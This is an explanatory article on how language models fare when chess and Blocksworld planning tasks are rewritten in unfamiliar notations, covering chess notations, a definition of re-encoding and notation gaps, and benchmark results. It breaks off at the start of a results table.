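# How language models fail when a familiar task is written in an unfamiliar notation

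## What it means to change only the notation

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, its training data, by adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often a few characters long, and the model reads and writes one token at a time. The text a user gives the model to continue is called the prompt, and it might be a question, a set of instructions or the first half of a chess game.

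Training data contains far more of some notations than of others. A model can therefore do a task well in the notation most common in its training data (the familiar notation) and badly when someone writes the same task another way. The usual example is chess, where people often say that a model that can play from modern move lists plays very badly in the notation of older English books. Testing that claim requires knowing that only the notation has changed, and even in chess this takes some care.

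One reason notation could matter is that models read text as tokens. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained small models only on chess games and made every square a single token, so e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 became the six tokens e2, e4, e7, e5, g1 and f3. They could then give a model the start of a game followed by f1 and read the next token as its prediction of where the piece on f1 would go. General-purpose models instead use tokens derived from the statistics of ordinary text. Common strings tend to get their own token and rare ones are split into several, so two spellings of the same chess move can reach the model as quite different sequences.

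### One opening in three notations

A chessboard has eight columns, called files, and eight rows, called ranks. Algebraic notation (SAN), the modern standard, letters the files a to h from White's left and numbers the ranks 1 to 8 from White's side, so each square has exactly one name. A move consists of the piece's letter (K, Q, R, B, or N for the knight) followed by the square where it lands, but pawns get no letter. The table shows the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, in algebraic notation and two other notations.

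| Move | Algebraic | Coordinate | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's first | e4 | e2e4 | P-K4 |
| Black's first | e5 | e7e5 | P-K4 |
| White's second | Nf3 | g1f3 | N-KB3 |
| Black's second | Nc6 | b8c6 | N-QB3 |
| White's third | Bb5 | f1b5 | B-N5 |

Coordinate notation (UCI) gives the starting square and then the landing square, without naming the piece that moves. Chess programs use it to exchange moves. The protocol document *UCI (=universal chess interface)* lists e1g1 for White castling on the king's side and e7e8q for a pawn that reaches the last rank and becomes a queen.

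Descriptive notation names each file after the piece that stands on it at the start of the game, so the e-file is the king's file (K), the f-file the king's bishop's (KB) and the c-file the queen's bishop's (QB). The ranks are counted from the side of whoever is moving, so every square has two names, and e4 is White's K4 and Black's K5. Both players' first moves in the table therefore read P-K4, although the pawns land on different squares. A January 1969 note in *Chess Life*, the American federation's magazine, explained that P-K4 is e4 when White plays it and e5 when Black does (reprinted in American Chess Magazine, 2024).

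Two further formats turn up constantly in work on language models. PGN stores a whole game: a few labelled lines for the players, place, date and result, then the moves in algebraic notation, as in 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. The newsgroup readers behind rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994) designed it for people to read and write easily and for programs to parse. FEN stores a single position. It descends from a shorthand that David Forsyth proposed in a Glasgow newspaper in 1883, which the chess historian Edward Winter reproduces. The starting position, as printed in *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022), is

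rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1

The string runs from the eighth rank down to the first, with capitals for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. After it come the side to move, the castling rights, any square open to an en passant capture (a special pawn capture), and two move counters. After 3. Bb5 in the Ruy Lopez the string reads

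r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3

Strong chess players have long played the same game while recording their moves in different notations. Google Arts & Culture's *A Dozen Scoresheets from World Championship Matches* includes a scoresheet that Capablanca wrote in descriptive notation during his 1927 match with Alekhine. On a sheet from 1935, Alekhine wrote the starting and ending squares of each move, as in d2-d4.

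English-language chess gave up descriptive notation around 1980, reluctantly and at different speeds. The international federation, FIDE, stopped recognising it in 1981, and FIDE's *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation* does not allow arbiters to accept a scoresheet in any other system as evidence. The change took longest in the United States. According to American Chess Magazine, *Chess Life* tried algebraic notation in a single column of chess problems in 1969, withdrew it in April 1970 "in response to public demand", and became fully algebraic only in 2002. As a result, well over a hundred years of English chess books use descriptive notation, while game databases and websites are overwhelmingly algebraic. A model's training data probably reflects that split. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) compares two notations that differ less, reporting that models make fewer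 illegal moves in PGN-style algebraic notation than in coordinate notation, and similarly attributes the difference to the likely mix of chess text in training data.

### Some moves make sense only with the board in view

Another short opening in descriptive notation is 1. P-K4 P-Q4 2. PxP QxP. The second pair of moves contains no squares. To convert it to coordinate notation, a reader has to work out that White has a pawn on e4 and Black has one on d5, so the only possible pawn capture is e4d5. The reader then has to work out that the black queen, whose file is now open, can take only one pawn, the white one on d5. The result is e2e4 d7d5 e4d5 d8d5. The same three characters, PxP, mean e5f4 after 1. P-K4 P-K4 2. P-KB4, and d5c4 after 1. P-Q4 P-Q4 2. P-QB4.

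Even a fuller entry in descriptive notation can leave the landing square ambiguous. *Tumbug* (Atkins, 2024), a study of ways to represent knowledge, uses the example KPxQP, meaning White's king's pawn takes the queen's pawn. Read alone, this entry allows five possible landing squares, d3 to d7, whereas the algebraic exd5 specifies the square.

Someone converting in the other direction, from algebraic exd5 to descriptive notation, must also know that the piece captured on d5 was a pawn. One of Winter's correspondents complained that Bxc6 can record the capture of a knight and then, when a bishop recaptures, the capture of a bishop. Algebraic notation also omits the starting square, which is why Toshniwal and colleagues chose coordinates for their models. In their example position, White has bishops on f1 and c1 that can both move, so a prompt ending in B could refer to either.

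In that position, reached by e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White can play the same bishop move as in the Ruy Lopez, f1b5, and in algebraic notation it is still Bb5. In descriptive notation, B-N5 is now ambiguous. White's other bishop can now reach g5, which is also a knight's fifth square, so the writer has to put B-QN5. The shortest correct name of a move can depend on what the other pieces can do.

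Even experts published ambiguous moves in descriptive notation. Winter checked one game from each of two well-known collections and found a PxP that could have captured either of two pawns, and a P-B3 that either bishop's pawn could have played. Automatic conversion to algebraic notation can also leave errors. *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)* (Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro, 2023) converted an old textbook using renaming rules and corrections by hand, but one of its sample sentences still mixes the two notations, with White playing Qf3 and Black's rook defending "on K3". Because the rook is Black's, K3 must mean e6, but a rule that only swapped file names would put the rook on e3.

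Some notations can be translated without knowing where the pieces are. Correspondence players have used a numeric notation that replaces the file letters with numbers, so e2e4 becomes 5254 and f1b5 becomes 6125. A lookup table with eight entries is enough to translate everything except the promotion letter. Two notations can therefore be equally unfamiliar to a model but require very different things of it. Descriptive notation not only changes the symbols but often leaves out a square, which the model must work out from the position. A model that fails in descriptive notation may have lost track of the pieces, or may never have learned what QB3 means, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

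### A definition of re-encoding

A re-encoding rewrites a task in another notation so that the correct answer, once translated, stays the same. Stated exactly, it needs two maps. Let *q* be a question in the familiar notation and *c*(*q*) its correct answer. One map, *f*, translates questions; the other, *g*, translates answers. Together they form a re-encoding if, for every question in the test,

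*c*′(*f*(*q*)) = *g*(*c*(*q*)),

where *c*′ gives the correct answer to a question in the new notation, under the same rules of chess. Translating the question and then answering it must lead to the same place as answering it and then translating the answer.

For example, let *q* be the question "After 1. e4 d5 2. exd5, how does Black recapture with the queen?" The correct answer is Qxd5. The translated question gives the game as 1. P-K4 P-Q4 2. PxP, and its correct answer is QxP, which is the translation of Qxd5 in that position.

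The words "in that position" matter because Bb5 is written B-N5 in some positions and B-QN5 in others, so *g* must depend on the question as well as the answer. It must also give different legal moves different names, or a wrong answer could translate into a right one. If a question has several right answers, as "name a legal move" usually does, *c*(*q*) is the set of them and the equation applies to the set. An ambiguous entry like the ones Winter found doesn't meet the definition because the translated question has no single meaning, and an examiner may mark the model wrong because of a mistake in the test.

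Whether a change affects only the notation depends on the question the model has to answer. Replacing a chess game's move list with the FEN string for its final position changes only the notation if the question is which moves are legal now, because the string contains everything needed to answer. If the question is what White's second move was, the replacement also removes necessary information, since different games can reach the same position and the string doesn't record the earlier moves.

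The definition guarantees that translating a question preserves its answer, but the translated question may be harder or easier. A FEN string gives the chess position directly, while a reader of a move list has to reconstruct it. In the queen example, the question in descriptive notation is arguably easier, because a reader who knows only that a queen takes a pawn can write QxP but would need to know the pawn's square to write Qxd5.

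The reader must also be able to learn the code, whether from earlier experience, from a key in the prompt or by working it out. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (Fauber, 2024) describes a fictional example of the last. The prisoner in Stefan Zweig's novella *The Royal Game* has a book of 150 chess games with no diagrams and no explanation of the symbols, and he gradually works out which characters stand for files and which for ranks.

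### The notation gap

The notation gap is a model's score on a task in its familiar notation minus its score on the same items re-encoded. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester asks a model for a legal move in each of 20 chess positions, first from an algebraic move list and then from a descriptive one, and gets these counts.

| | Right in descriptive | Wrong in descriptive |
|---|---|---|
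| Right in algebraic | 9 | 7 |
| Wrong in algebraic | 1 | 3 |

The model gets 16 of 20 positions right in algebraic notation (80%) and 10 of 20 in descriptive notation (50%), a gap of 30 percentage points. The gap can also be calculated from the positions the model gets right in only one notation. There are 7 it gets right only in algebraic and 1 only in descriptive, and (7 − 1) / 20 = 30%. The other 12 positions don't affect the gap because the model is either right in both notations or wrong in both.

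Pairing the items keeps differences in difficulty out of the comparison. If the tester had instead taken 20 algebraic questions from a modern database and 20 descriptive ones from a Victorian book, the scores might again be 80% and 50%. But the old games could simply contain harder positions, on which the model would have scored 50% in any notation, and the true gap would then be zero. With paired items, each position is tested in both notations, so its difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

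Pairing also helps a tester judge whether the difference could be due to chance. If notation made no difference, each of the eight positions on which the two answers disagree would be equally likely to favor either notation, and a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would still occur about 7% of the time. A 30-point difference on 20 positions is therefore only suggestive. Many models can also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a careful tester repeats the questions in one notation to see how many disagreements appear without any translation.

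A near-zero gap between a model's scores in two notations can mean that it does the task equally well in both or equally badly, so the gap has to be interpreted alongside the scores themselves. When Fauber gave ten openly available models of up to 8 billion parameters a list of occupied squares and asked for a move, none produced a legal one, so changing the notation could not have lowered their scores.

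### New notation, new content, new rules

Poor results on an unfamiliar-looking chess question can have at least three sources, and the definition helps to keep them apart. After 3. Bb5 in the Ruy Lopez, Black's commonest reply is a6. Writing the game in descriptive notation and expecting P-QR3 changes the notation alone. (The Q is necessary. P-R3, as Atkins points out, covers four different pawn moves, two for each player.)

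Changing the content of a task is different from changing its notation. The chess opening 1. a4 h5 2. Ra3 Rh6 is legal and written in standard algebraic notation, but people rarely play it, so a model's training data probably contains few games that continue from it. If the model then suggests an illegal third move, the likely cause is its reliance on familiar sequences, since the notation is familiar.

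A rule change alters the task itself, so some correct answers differ. For example, if someone asks whether White may castle after 3...a6 in the Ruy Lopez, the answer is yes in standard chess but no in a variant without castling, even though the position and notation are the same. This change isn't a re-encoding that translates "yes" to "no", because that translation would have to hold for the whole test, and most of the other legal moves are still legal. Researchers have also tested models on changed rules, where a low score can come from difficulty with the new rules even when the model reads the notation perfectly.

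Real variants can combine all three changes. Chess960 starts with the back-rank pieces shuffled, which leads to new positions, requires a modified castling rule and causes problems for the notations. *UCI engine communication*, part of the documentation for the widely used programming library python-chess, states that e1g1, the usual coordinate entry for castling, is not always unique in Chess960. Descriptive notation has a bigger problem, because its "king's file" is the file where the king starts, which need not be the e-file in Chess960.

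## Chess in unfamiliar notations

### The claim about descriptive notation

The claim that models can play from modern move lists but not from descriptive notation has no identifiable author, date or model, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of it. It may well be true of some models, since descriptive notation often leaves out the square. But the claim only illustrates what a notation gap would look like and isn't evidence that one exists.

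Work on old chess books doesn't measure how well models read descriptive notation, because researchers translate the moves before a model sees them. When Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro converted their textbook, they also had to correct mistakes that text-recognition software had made in digitizing it. The descriptive notation in models' training data may contain similar errors, which would add to the notation's own difficulties.

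A proper test would take little work. A tester could cut off a few hundred database games after ten moves and ask the model for a legal next move, separately varying the notation of the game and the notation of the answer. A model that fails only when it has to answer in descriptive notation has probably followed the game and misnamed its move, writing B-N5 where the position requires B-QN5. If it fails whenever the game is given in descriptive notation, even when it may answer in algebraic, it has trouble reading the game.

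### How well models play

The claim also needs a date because chess strength varies greatly between models. ChessBench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* covers language models released between November 2022 and November 2026. Its ratings approximate those for slow games on Lichess, a free chess website. On such scales, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. The table shows a selection of the models, with brackets showing how much reasoning each did before answering.

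| Player | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sep 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sep 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
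| GPT-5.1 (high) | Nov 2025 | 1430 | 1277 to 1582 | 39 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (none) | Nov 2025 | 487 | 373 to 600 | 59 | 96.1% |
| Random legal moves | – | 400 | fixed | 2003 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (none) | Sep 2025 | 107 | 19 to 196 | 201 | 91.0% |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | Jun 2023 | −250 | −338 to −162 | 259 | 75.6% |

The benchmark converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating to roughly 2130 on the international federation's scale, which is the level of a strong club player and well short of the 2500 that a grandmaster needs. The estimate is based on 13 games, so the order of the top few models could easily change. The opponents are chess engines and other language models. According to the benchmark's page, ratings would be lower against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness.

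A model's rating can fall below the random player's because the scale has no minimum and illegal moves lose games. ChessBench LLM allows a model one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move forfeits the game.

Each prompt contains the position as a FEN string, a board drawn in text characters and the moves so far in algebraic notation. The model has to answer in coordinate notation. A high rating therefore shows that a model can write coordinate moves, but not that it can read FEN, because it could be relying on the move list or the drawing.

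### Move lists and drawn boards in 2023

The best-known reports that performance differs between chess formats date from 2023 and concern ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, which then ran mainly on GPT-3.5. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a post on a discussion forum, estimated that ChatGPT played at about 1000 Elo, the level of a casual player, when given the game as a list of moves. Its moves were usually legal until somewhere between move 20 and move 30. In one game, it was a couple of pieces ahead of a weakened version of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, but at move 29 it began to invent moves for both players. In another, it checkmated the post's author in 24 moves but failed to recognize the checkmate, even when asked what to play next.

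Readers who gave ChatGPT boards instead of move lists had less success. In *Could illegal moves be explicitly prohibited in the prompt*, a discussion of the post, they reported that ChatGPT made mistakes with drawn boards and boards built from Unicode chess symbols, and struggled to say which squares a knight attacked. One guess was that the model had seen too little FEN, a standard notation for chess positions. As a test, a commenter proposed looking for a way to write down a middlegame position so that ChatGPT would make legal moves from it at the first prompt.

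These results are less surprising than they first seem, because a text board takes some work to read even though it spares the reader from reconstructing the position. In the FEN string for the Ruy Lopez after 3. Bb5, the fifth rank is 1B2p3. To place the black pawn on the e-file, a reader has to count one empty square, a bishop and two more empty squares. The reader then has to count again in another part of the string to see that Black's king is on the same file. A move list gives the pawn's square directly, as e5.

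The reports are weak evidence that notation affects performance, since nobody gave the model the same positions in both formats and counted the results. Drawing a board is also a different task from choosing a move. A game that ChatGPT plays from the first move starts in a familiar opening, whereas a middlegame board given in a prompt may show a position that was not in its training data.

Familiar notation didn't guarantee good play either. *Large Language Models on the Chessboard* had GPT-3.5 play Black against Stockfish in August 2023, using algebraic notation and giving it little more than an instruction to play and White's first move. *Large Language Models on the Chessboard* (2023) nevertheless discusses forgetfulness and inconsistency, and suggests that they come from applying attention learned on ordinary language to a formal one. (Attention is the mechanism by which these models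 draw on earlier tokens.)

The layout around the moves may matter as much as the moves themselves. Carlini built a chess bot by giving a 2023 language model the PGN record of all the moves so far and having it predict the next one. The bot played rather like a person. In a loss to one of Carlini's coworkers, it reached a strong position, then sacrificed a rook on move 21 for an attack that didn't work. Carlini's prompt looked like the first part of a game file, which a model trained to continue text is likely to continue with a plausible move. In a chat, the same symbols, such as Nf3, would be scattered through a conversation.

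### The games in GPT-4's training data

OpenAI stated in an appendix to its December 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI kept only games between players rated 1800 or higher, about the level of a good club player. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought this probably explained why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by November 2024.

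According to this exposure account, a model that learns to predict the next token of a PGN file is practicing how to read a game in algebraic notation and produce the move a decent player would make next. Filtering the games by rating improves the moves it learns to imitate. This practice doesn't require it to read a FEN string or to write Nf3 as g1f3. If the account is right, models should play well from PGN and worse from other formats, and the size of the gap should depend on what else each developer put into the training data.

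GPT-4's results on ChessBench LLM fit that prediction. It had certainly seen PGN games by competent players, but when it had to answer in coordinate notation, about one move in eight was illegal at the first attempt, and its rating was well below the random player's. So having seen good games wasn't enough for it to play well in every format. The notation may not be the only reason, however. GPT-4 was a chat model, and the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant could have weakened its chess or made its skill harder to elicit.

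GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is harder for the exposure account to explain. OpenAI released it three months after GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, and it rates almost 1,900 points higher and makes far fewer illegal moves. It is built to complete text, while GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 is built for conversation, so the exposure account could easily explain the gap if the benchmark let GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continue a game record. But ChessBench LLM's description gives only one format for all models. If GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct received that format too, it played respectable chess in coordinate notation, and unfamiliarity with the format can't explain why GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 did so badly.

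OpenAI's disclosure also covers only GPT-4's training data, not GPT-3.5's, and it omits the number of games and whether the data also contained FEN strings or coordinate notation. Without these details, exposure remains a plausible explanation that outsiders can't check directly. Experiments that train models on one chess format and test them on another come closer to a direct check.

### Does coordinate notation lower benchmark scores?

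Many chess benchmarks require coordinate notation because software can check it easily. *ChessQA*, a benchmark of questions about tactics, positions and the rules, uses it. *LLM Chess* (2025) uses it for every move and starts a new conversation for each of the model's turns. *LLM Chess* grew out of a class demonstration of language models playing each other. Saplin, who started the project, found that the simple prompts from the class never led to a finished game and that models couldn't beat an opponent that moved at random.

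If models are worse in that notation, these benchmarks underestimate how well they can play. This would especially matter for *LLM Chess*, which concludes that leading models reason well in other fields but fail to transfer that ability to chess. Part of the shortfall might come from the way they have to write their moves.

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, from July 2026, provides the most direct evidence, an observation that models make fewer illegal moves in PGN-style notation. The study used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model. However, the observation appears in the appendix with the study's prompts, not among the main experiments, and is given without a figure for the size of the difference.

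A notation that makes a model play even slightly more illegal moves could have a large effect on its rating, because an illegal move can forfeit the game. If each move independently has a 99.5% chance of being legal, the model gets through a 40-move game without an illegal move about 82% of the time (0.995 to the power of 40). At 97.5%, the figure drops to 36%.

The strongest models of late 2026 make few illegal moves even in coordinate notation. Gemini 4 Carbon's moves on ChessBench LLM are legal 99.8% of the time in that notation, so switching to algebraic notation could prevent at most one illegal move per 500 moves. Older models had far more room to improve. Coordinate notation could also make a model choose worse legal moves, which the legality figures don't measure. This could happen, for example, because the model can no longer continue a move list in the format in which it saw strong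 players' games.

Coordinate notation may also help. It never requires the writer to check whether another piece of the same kind could reach the same square, and a reasoning model can think in algebraic notation and convert only the final move. The effect on benchmark scores will remain unknown until someone publishes an experiment that runs a range of models on the same positions twice, changing only the notation of the answer.

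*Chess Puzzles*, a benchmark published by the research group Epoch AI in December 2025, would be convenient for testing models on unfamiliar chess notations. It contains 100 computer-generated positions, each with a single best move. Models read a FEN string and submit a coordinate move such as b1c3. At publication, no leading model solved 40% of the puzzles. The two best of five human players, rated 2400 and 2035, each solved 75% of a sample of 20. A player rated 1700 solved 47% of 19 puzzles, with one excluded because the player had accidentally seen its solution.

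The current version, from October 2026, accepts only an exact match with the answer key, apart from differences in case, punctuation and spacing. A model that found the right move but submitted it as Nc3 would get no credit. This may be rare, because Epoch AI tells models which format to use, but such an error would have nothing to do with chess ability. An audit of the earlier version found a similar but larger problem, in which several configurations of Claude often used up their token budget without submitting a move. The current version asks for an immediate answer when the budget runs out.

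### Rotated boards, mirrored boards and prose

In the most extensive study of how models handle equivalent chess positions, *Beyond Accuracy* (December 2025), Song, Wang and colleagues asked six models to evaluate positions and then altered versions whose correct evaluation follows from the original. The models answered in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) from White's point of view, so +100 means White is better by about one pawn. Each test had 500 items.

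Four of the tests used equivalent or nearly equivalent versions of a position:

- The mirror test exchanged left and right, so that the a-file became the h-file. The evaluation should stay the same. This is exact only if neither side can still castle, because a king on e1 ends up on d1.
- The color swap made White's pieces Black's and the reverse, which should change the sign of the evaluation and nothing else.
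- The rotation test turned the board by 180 degrees. Pawns move in only one direction, so this preserves the value only on boards without pawns.
- The format test compared a FEN string with a description of the position in ordinary prose.

Strictly speaking, only the format test changes the notation. The other tests give the model a different position in the same notation. A mirrored FEN string could also be read as the original position in a notation that letters the files from right to left, but nobody told the models to read it that way.

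The table gives the average difference between a model's two evaluations in the study's first version, after correcting for the sign change expected when the colors are swapped. The last column gives the average distance between the model's evaluation and Stockfish's on a separate set of positions. All figures are in centipawns.

| Model | Mirror | Color swap | Rotation | FEN and prose | Distance from Stockfish |
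|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 196 | 199 | 627 | 62 | 330 |
| GPT-5.1 | 181 | 217 | 2,531 | 48 | 362 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 95 | 368 | 726 | 36 | 394 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 235 | 254 | 997 | 121 | 443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 747 | 777 | 855 | 261 | 595 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 517 | 786 | 1,047 | 476 | 736 |

GPT-5.1's figure of 2,531 stands out, and the first version emphasized it. It described GPT-5.1 as a "brittle specialist" that had memorized evaluations of standard positions, and said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo, by contrast, genuinely understood chess.

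That contrast disappeared when the answers were examined more closely. In a revised version, Song and colleagues report that all six models failed on rotation. Each model's two evaluations came within 300 centipawns of each other in at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs. In many of the other pairs, the model had given no evaluation, or one so extreme that it was equivalent to a forced mate. An average over the remaining pairs leaves out most of the failures, so a model could look fairly consistent because it had given no evaluation for the positions it couldn't read.

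The six models together gave no evaluation for 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions, compared with 355 before rotation. Most of these responses to rotated positions called the position illegal, often because the model misread one side as having two kings.

One of the study's own examples shows how little has to change. With a white king on d2, a white rook on d1 and a black king on d5, the board part of the FEN string is

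8/8/8/3k4/8/8/3K4/3R4

and after a 180-degree rotation it is

4R3/4K3/8/8/4k3/8/8/8

which is the same string backwards. Every piece keeps its relation to every other piece. But FEN starts with the eighth rank, where Black's pieces begin the game, so a model has mostly seen strings with Black's pieces near the front and White's near the end. Song and colleagues suggest that the models depend on this usual order. If so, the failure begins with reading the position, before any judgment about who is winning, and it is another case of the exposure account.

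The positions may explain some of the failure. Song and colleagues made them by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns, which produces boards that no real game would reach. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the original also allowed castling and the rotated version didn't, so the two were only approximately equal in value. But the unrotated boards were just as strange, and the models answered far more of them, so rotation must account for at least part of the failure.

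The other changes caused smaller but still substantial problems. Across the mirror, color and format tests, the share of answer pairs that differed by more than 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight or bishop, ranged from 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 40.9% for Grok 4.1 Fast. These shares again exclude pairs with missing or extreme answers, which made up about a third of the 1,500 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

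Without the rotation test, GPT-5.1 moves from the second least consistent of the six models to the most consistent. The models then rank the same by consistency as by accuracy, except that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swap the top two places. This undermines the first version's main argument, that a model can be accurate on ordinary positions and still lack the understanding that consistency requires.

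The column for FEN and prose, which is the relevant one for notation, has the smallest figure in every row. Taken at face value, these figures mean that changing the notation disturbed the models less than changing the position did. The first version presented Kimi K2 Turbo's 36 centipawns as a sign that the model's understanding doesn't depend on the format.

The test can't support so strong a claim. The sample description in the first version names the opening, notes Black's king is still in the center and includes the remark that the evaluation slightly favors White. A model could match its own evaluation of the FEN by copying that last remark. The prose also deliberately omits coordinates, so it doesn't fully encode the position. Such omissions can hurt performance. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, models usually played puzzles better when given an engine's plan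 as structured data than when given a prose account of it.

Agreement between a model's answers in two formats is also different from a notation gap, which is the difference in how often the model is right in each format. Kimi K2 Turbo's evaluations of ordinary positions differed from Stockfish's by nearly 400 centipawns on average, and a model that inaccurate could still give almost the same wrong answer in both formats.

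All the models but Gemini 2.5 Flash, five of the six, answered without reasoning first, and models play chess poorly that way. On ChessBench LLM, GPT-5.1 is rated 487 without reasoning and 1430 with a lot of it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning is rated below the random player. Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed on rotation, but it differs from the other models in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning. Song and colleagues point out that isolating it would require testing the same model with and without reasoning.

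## Planning problems and language puzzles with the words replaced

Chess notations leave out different information, so it is hard to change only the symbols. This is simpler with planning problems and language puzzles, because a tester can replace the words using a fixed list without changing the problem's structure.

### Blocksworld in disguise

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in AI planning. Blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a robot hand that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange them to reach a given goal. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put down a block on the table, unstack a block from another block, or stack a block on another. Five kinds of fact describe any situation: a block is on the table, a block is on another block, a block is clear (has nothing on top), the hand is empty, and the hand is holding a block. The problem description states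 which facts each action requires and which it changes. A correct answer, called a plan, is any sequence of legal actions that reaches the goal.

In February 2023, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues gave the actions and facts unrelated names and called the result Mystery Blocksworld. They adapted the idea from an earlier disguised planning problem created by Drew McDermott. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the aim was to test whether models reason abstractly or use common-sense knowledge, such as the meaning of an action's name. The table shows one action in both versions, using the word list from *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024).

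| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up A | attack A |
| Required beforehand | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | province A, planet A, harmony |
| True afterwards | the hand is holding A | pain A |
| No longer true afterwards | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | province A, planet A, harmony |

Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B. The shortest plan is to unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A and stack A on B. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same plan is written "feast C A, succumb C, attack A, overcome A B".

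This is a re-encoding that is easy to translate, because the same list of ten words converts both the question and the answer, however the blocks are arranged.

*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) likens Mystery Blocksworld to the "wug test", in which a child is shown a made-up creature called a wug and asked what two of them are called. A child who has never heard the word but answers "wugs" must know the rule for plurals. The comparison is imperfect because Mystery Blocksworld uses words that already have meanings, such as "attack" and "harmony", rather than invented ones like "wug".

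Replacing the words makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches systematically for a plan, because it treats names only as labels. To decide whether it can pick up block A, it checks whether its list of current facts contains the label for "clear" attached to A. If a tester changes the labels consistently, the planner can run the same search and produce the same plan with the new labels. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a planner called Fast Downward solved all 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

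### From GPT-4 to o1

The 600 problems come from PlanBench, the group's benchmark, and involve three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. A second paper, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (May 2023), reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of them (35%) when they were described in English, without a worked example. It solved one when the names were misleading and none when they were random strings.

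*PlanBench*, a 2022 paper whose later revisions cover GPT-4, gives slightly higher counts for the renamed problems, 26 with misleading names and 12 with random ones. It concludes that GPT-4's success on ordinary Blocksworld came more likely from pattern matching than from reasoning, since reasoning should have worked with the new names too. The sharp drop shows that GPT-4 depended on the original names. But "pattern matching" could refer to either of two quite different abilities, recalling Blocksworld plans from training data or using the ordinary meanings of "stack" and "pick up" to keep track of the blocks.

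GPT-4 also did worse when only the format changed. Planning researchers usually write problems in PDDL, a formal language. GPT-4 solved 106 of the 600 problems (about 18%) in PDDL with the ordinary names, 17 percentage points lower than in English. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* found that models without special training in reasoning generally did better in English, even though English descriptions can be ambiguous.

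OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did far better in September 2024. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. In another domain, with more possible actions at each step, it solved 94% of 200 ordinary problems and 52% of the disguised ones.

The notation gap for misleading names grew from about 35 points for GPT-4 to 45 for o1-preview, even though the score on the disguised problems rose from almost zero to more than 50%. GPT-4's gap couldn't have been larger, because it solved only 35% of the problems in their original wording.

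The 37.3% figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues made the random version because they suspected o1-preview might have seen the original Mystery names in its training data. But they also switched to a new prompt format in PDDL, which may account for some of the further drop.

Fine-tuning on the ordinary names can produce an even more complete failure. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes a language model trained as a planner without any disguised problems. It produced no valid plans for disguised Blocksworld. Instead of following the new description, it tended to write actions from the original Blocksworld, which would have been wrong even if the underlying plan was right.

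### Harder problems and newer models

PlanBench problems are small, and a model that solves nearly all of them in ordinary English may still fail on larger ones. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld, an elevator problem and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Some of the problems have hundreds of blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. The study first appeared as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, and a 2026 revision added newer models.

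Each model received the problem in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a separate program checked its plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names of actions, facts and objects. The table shows how many problems each model solved out of 360.

| Model or planner | Released | Ordinary names | Random names | Gap (percentage points) |
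|---|---|---|---|---|
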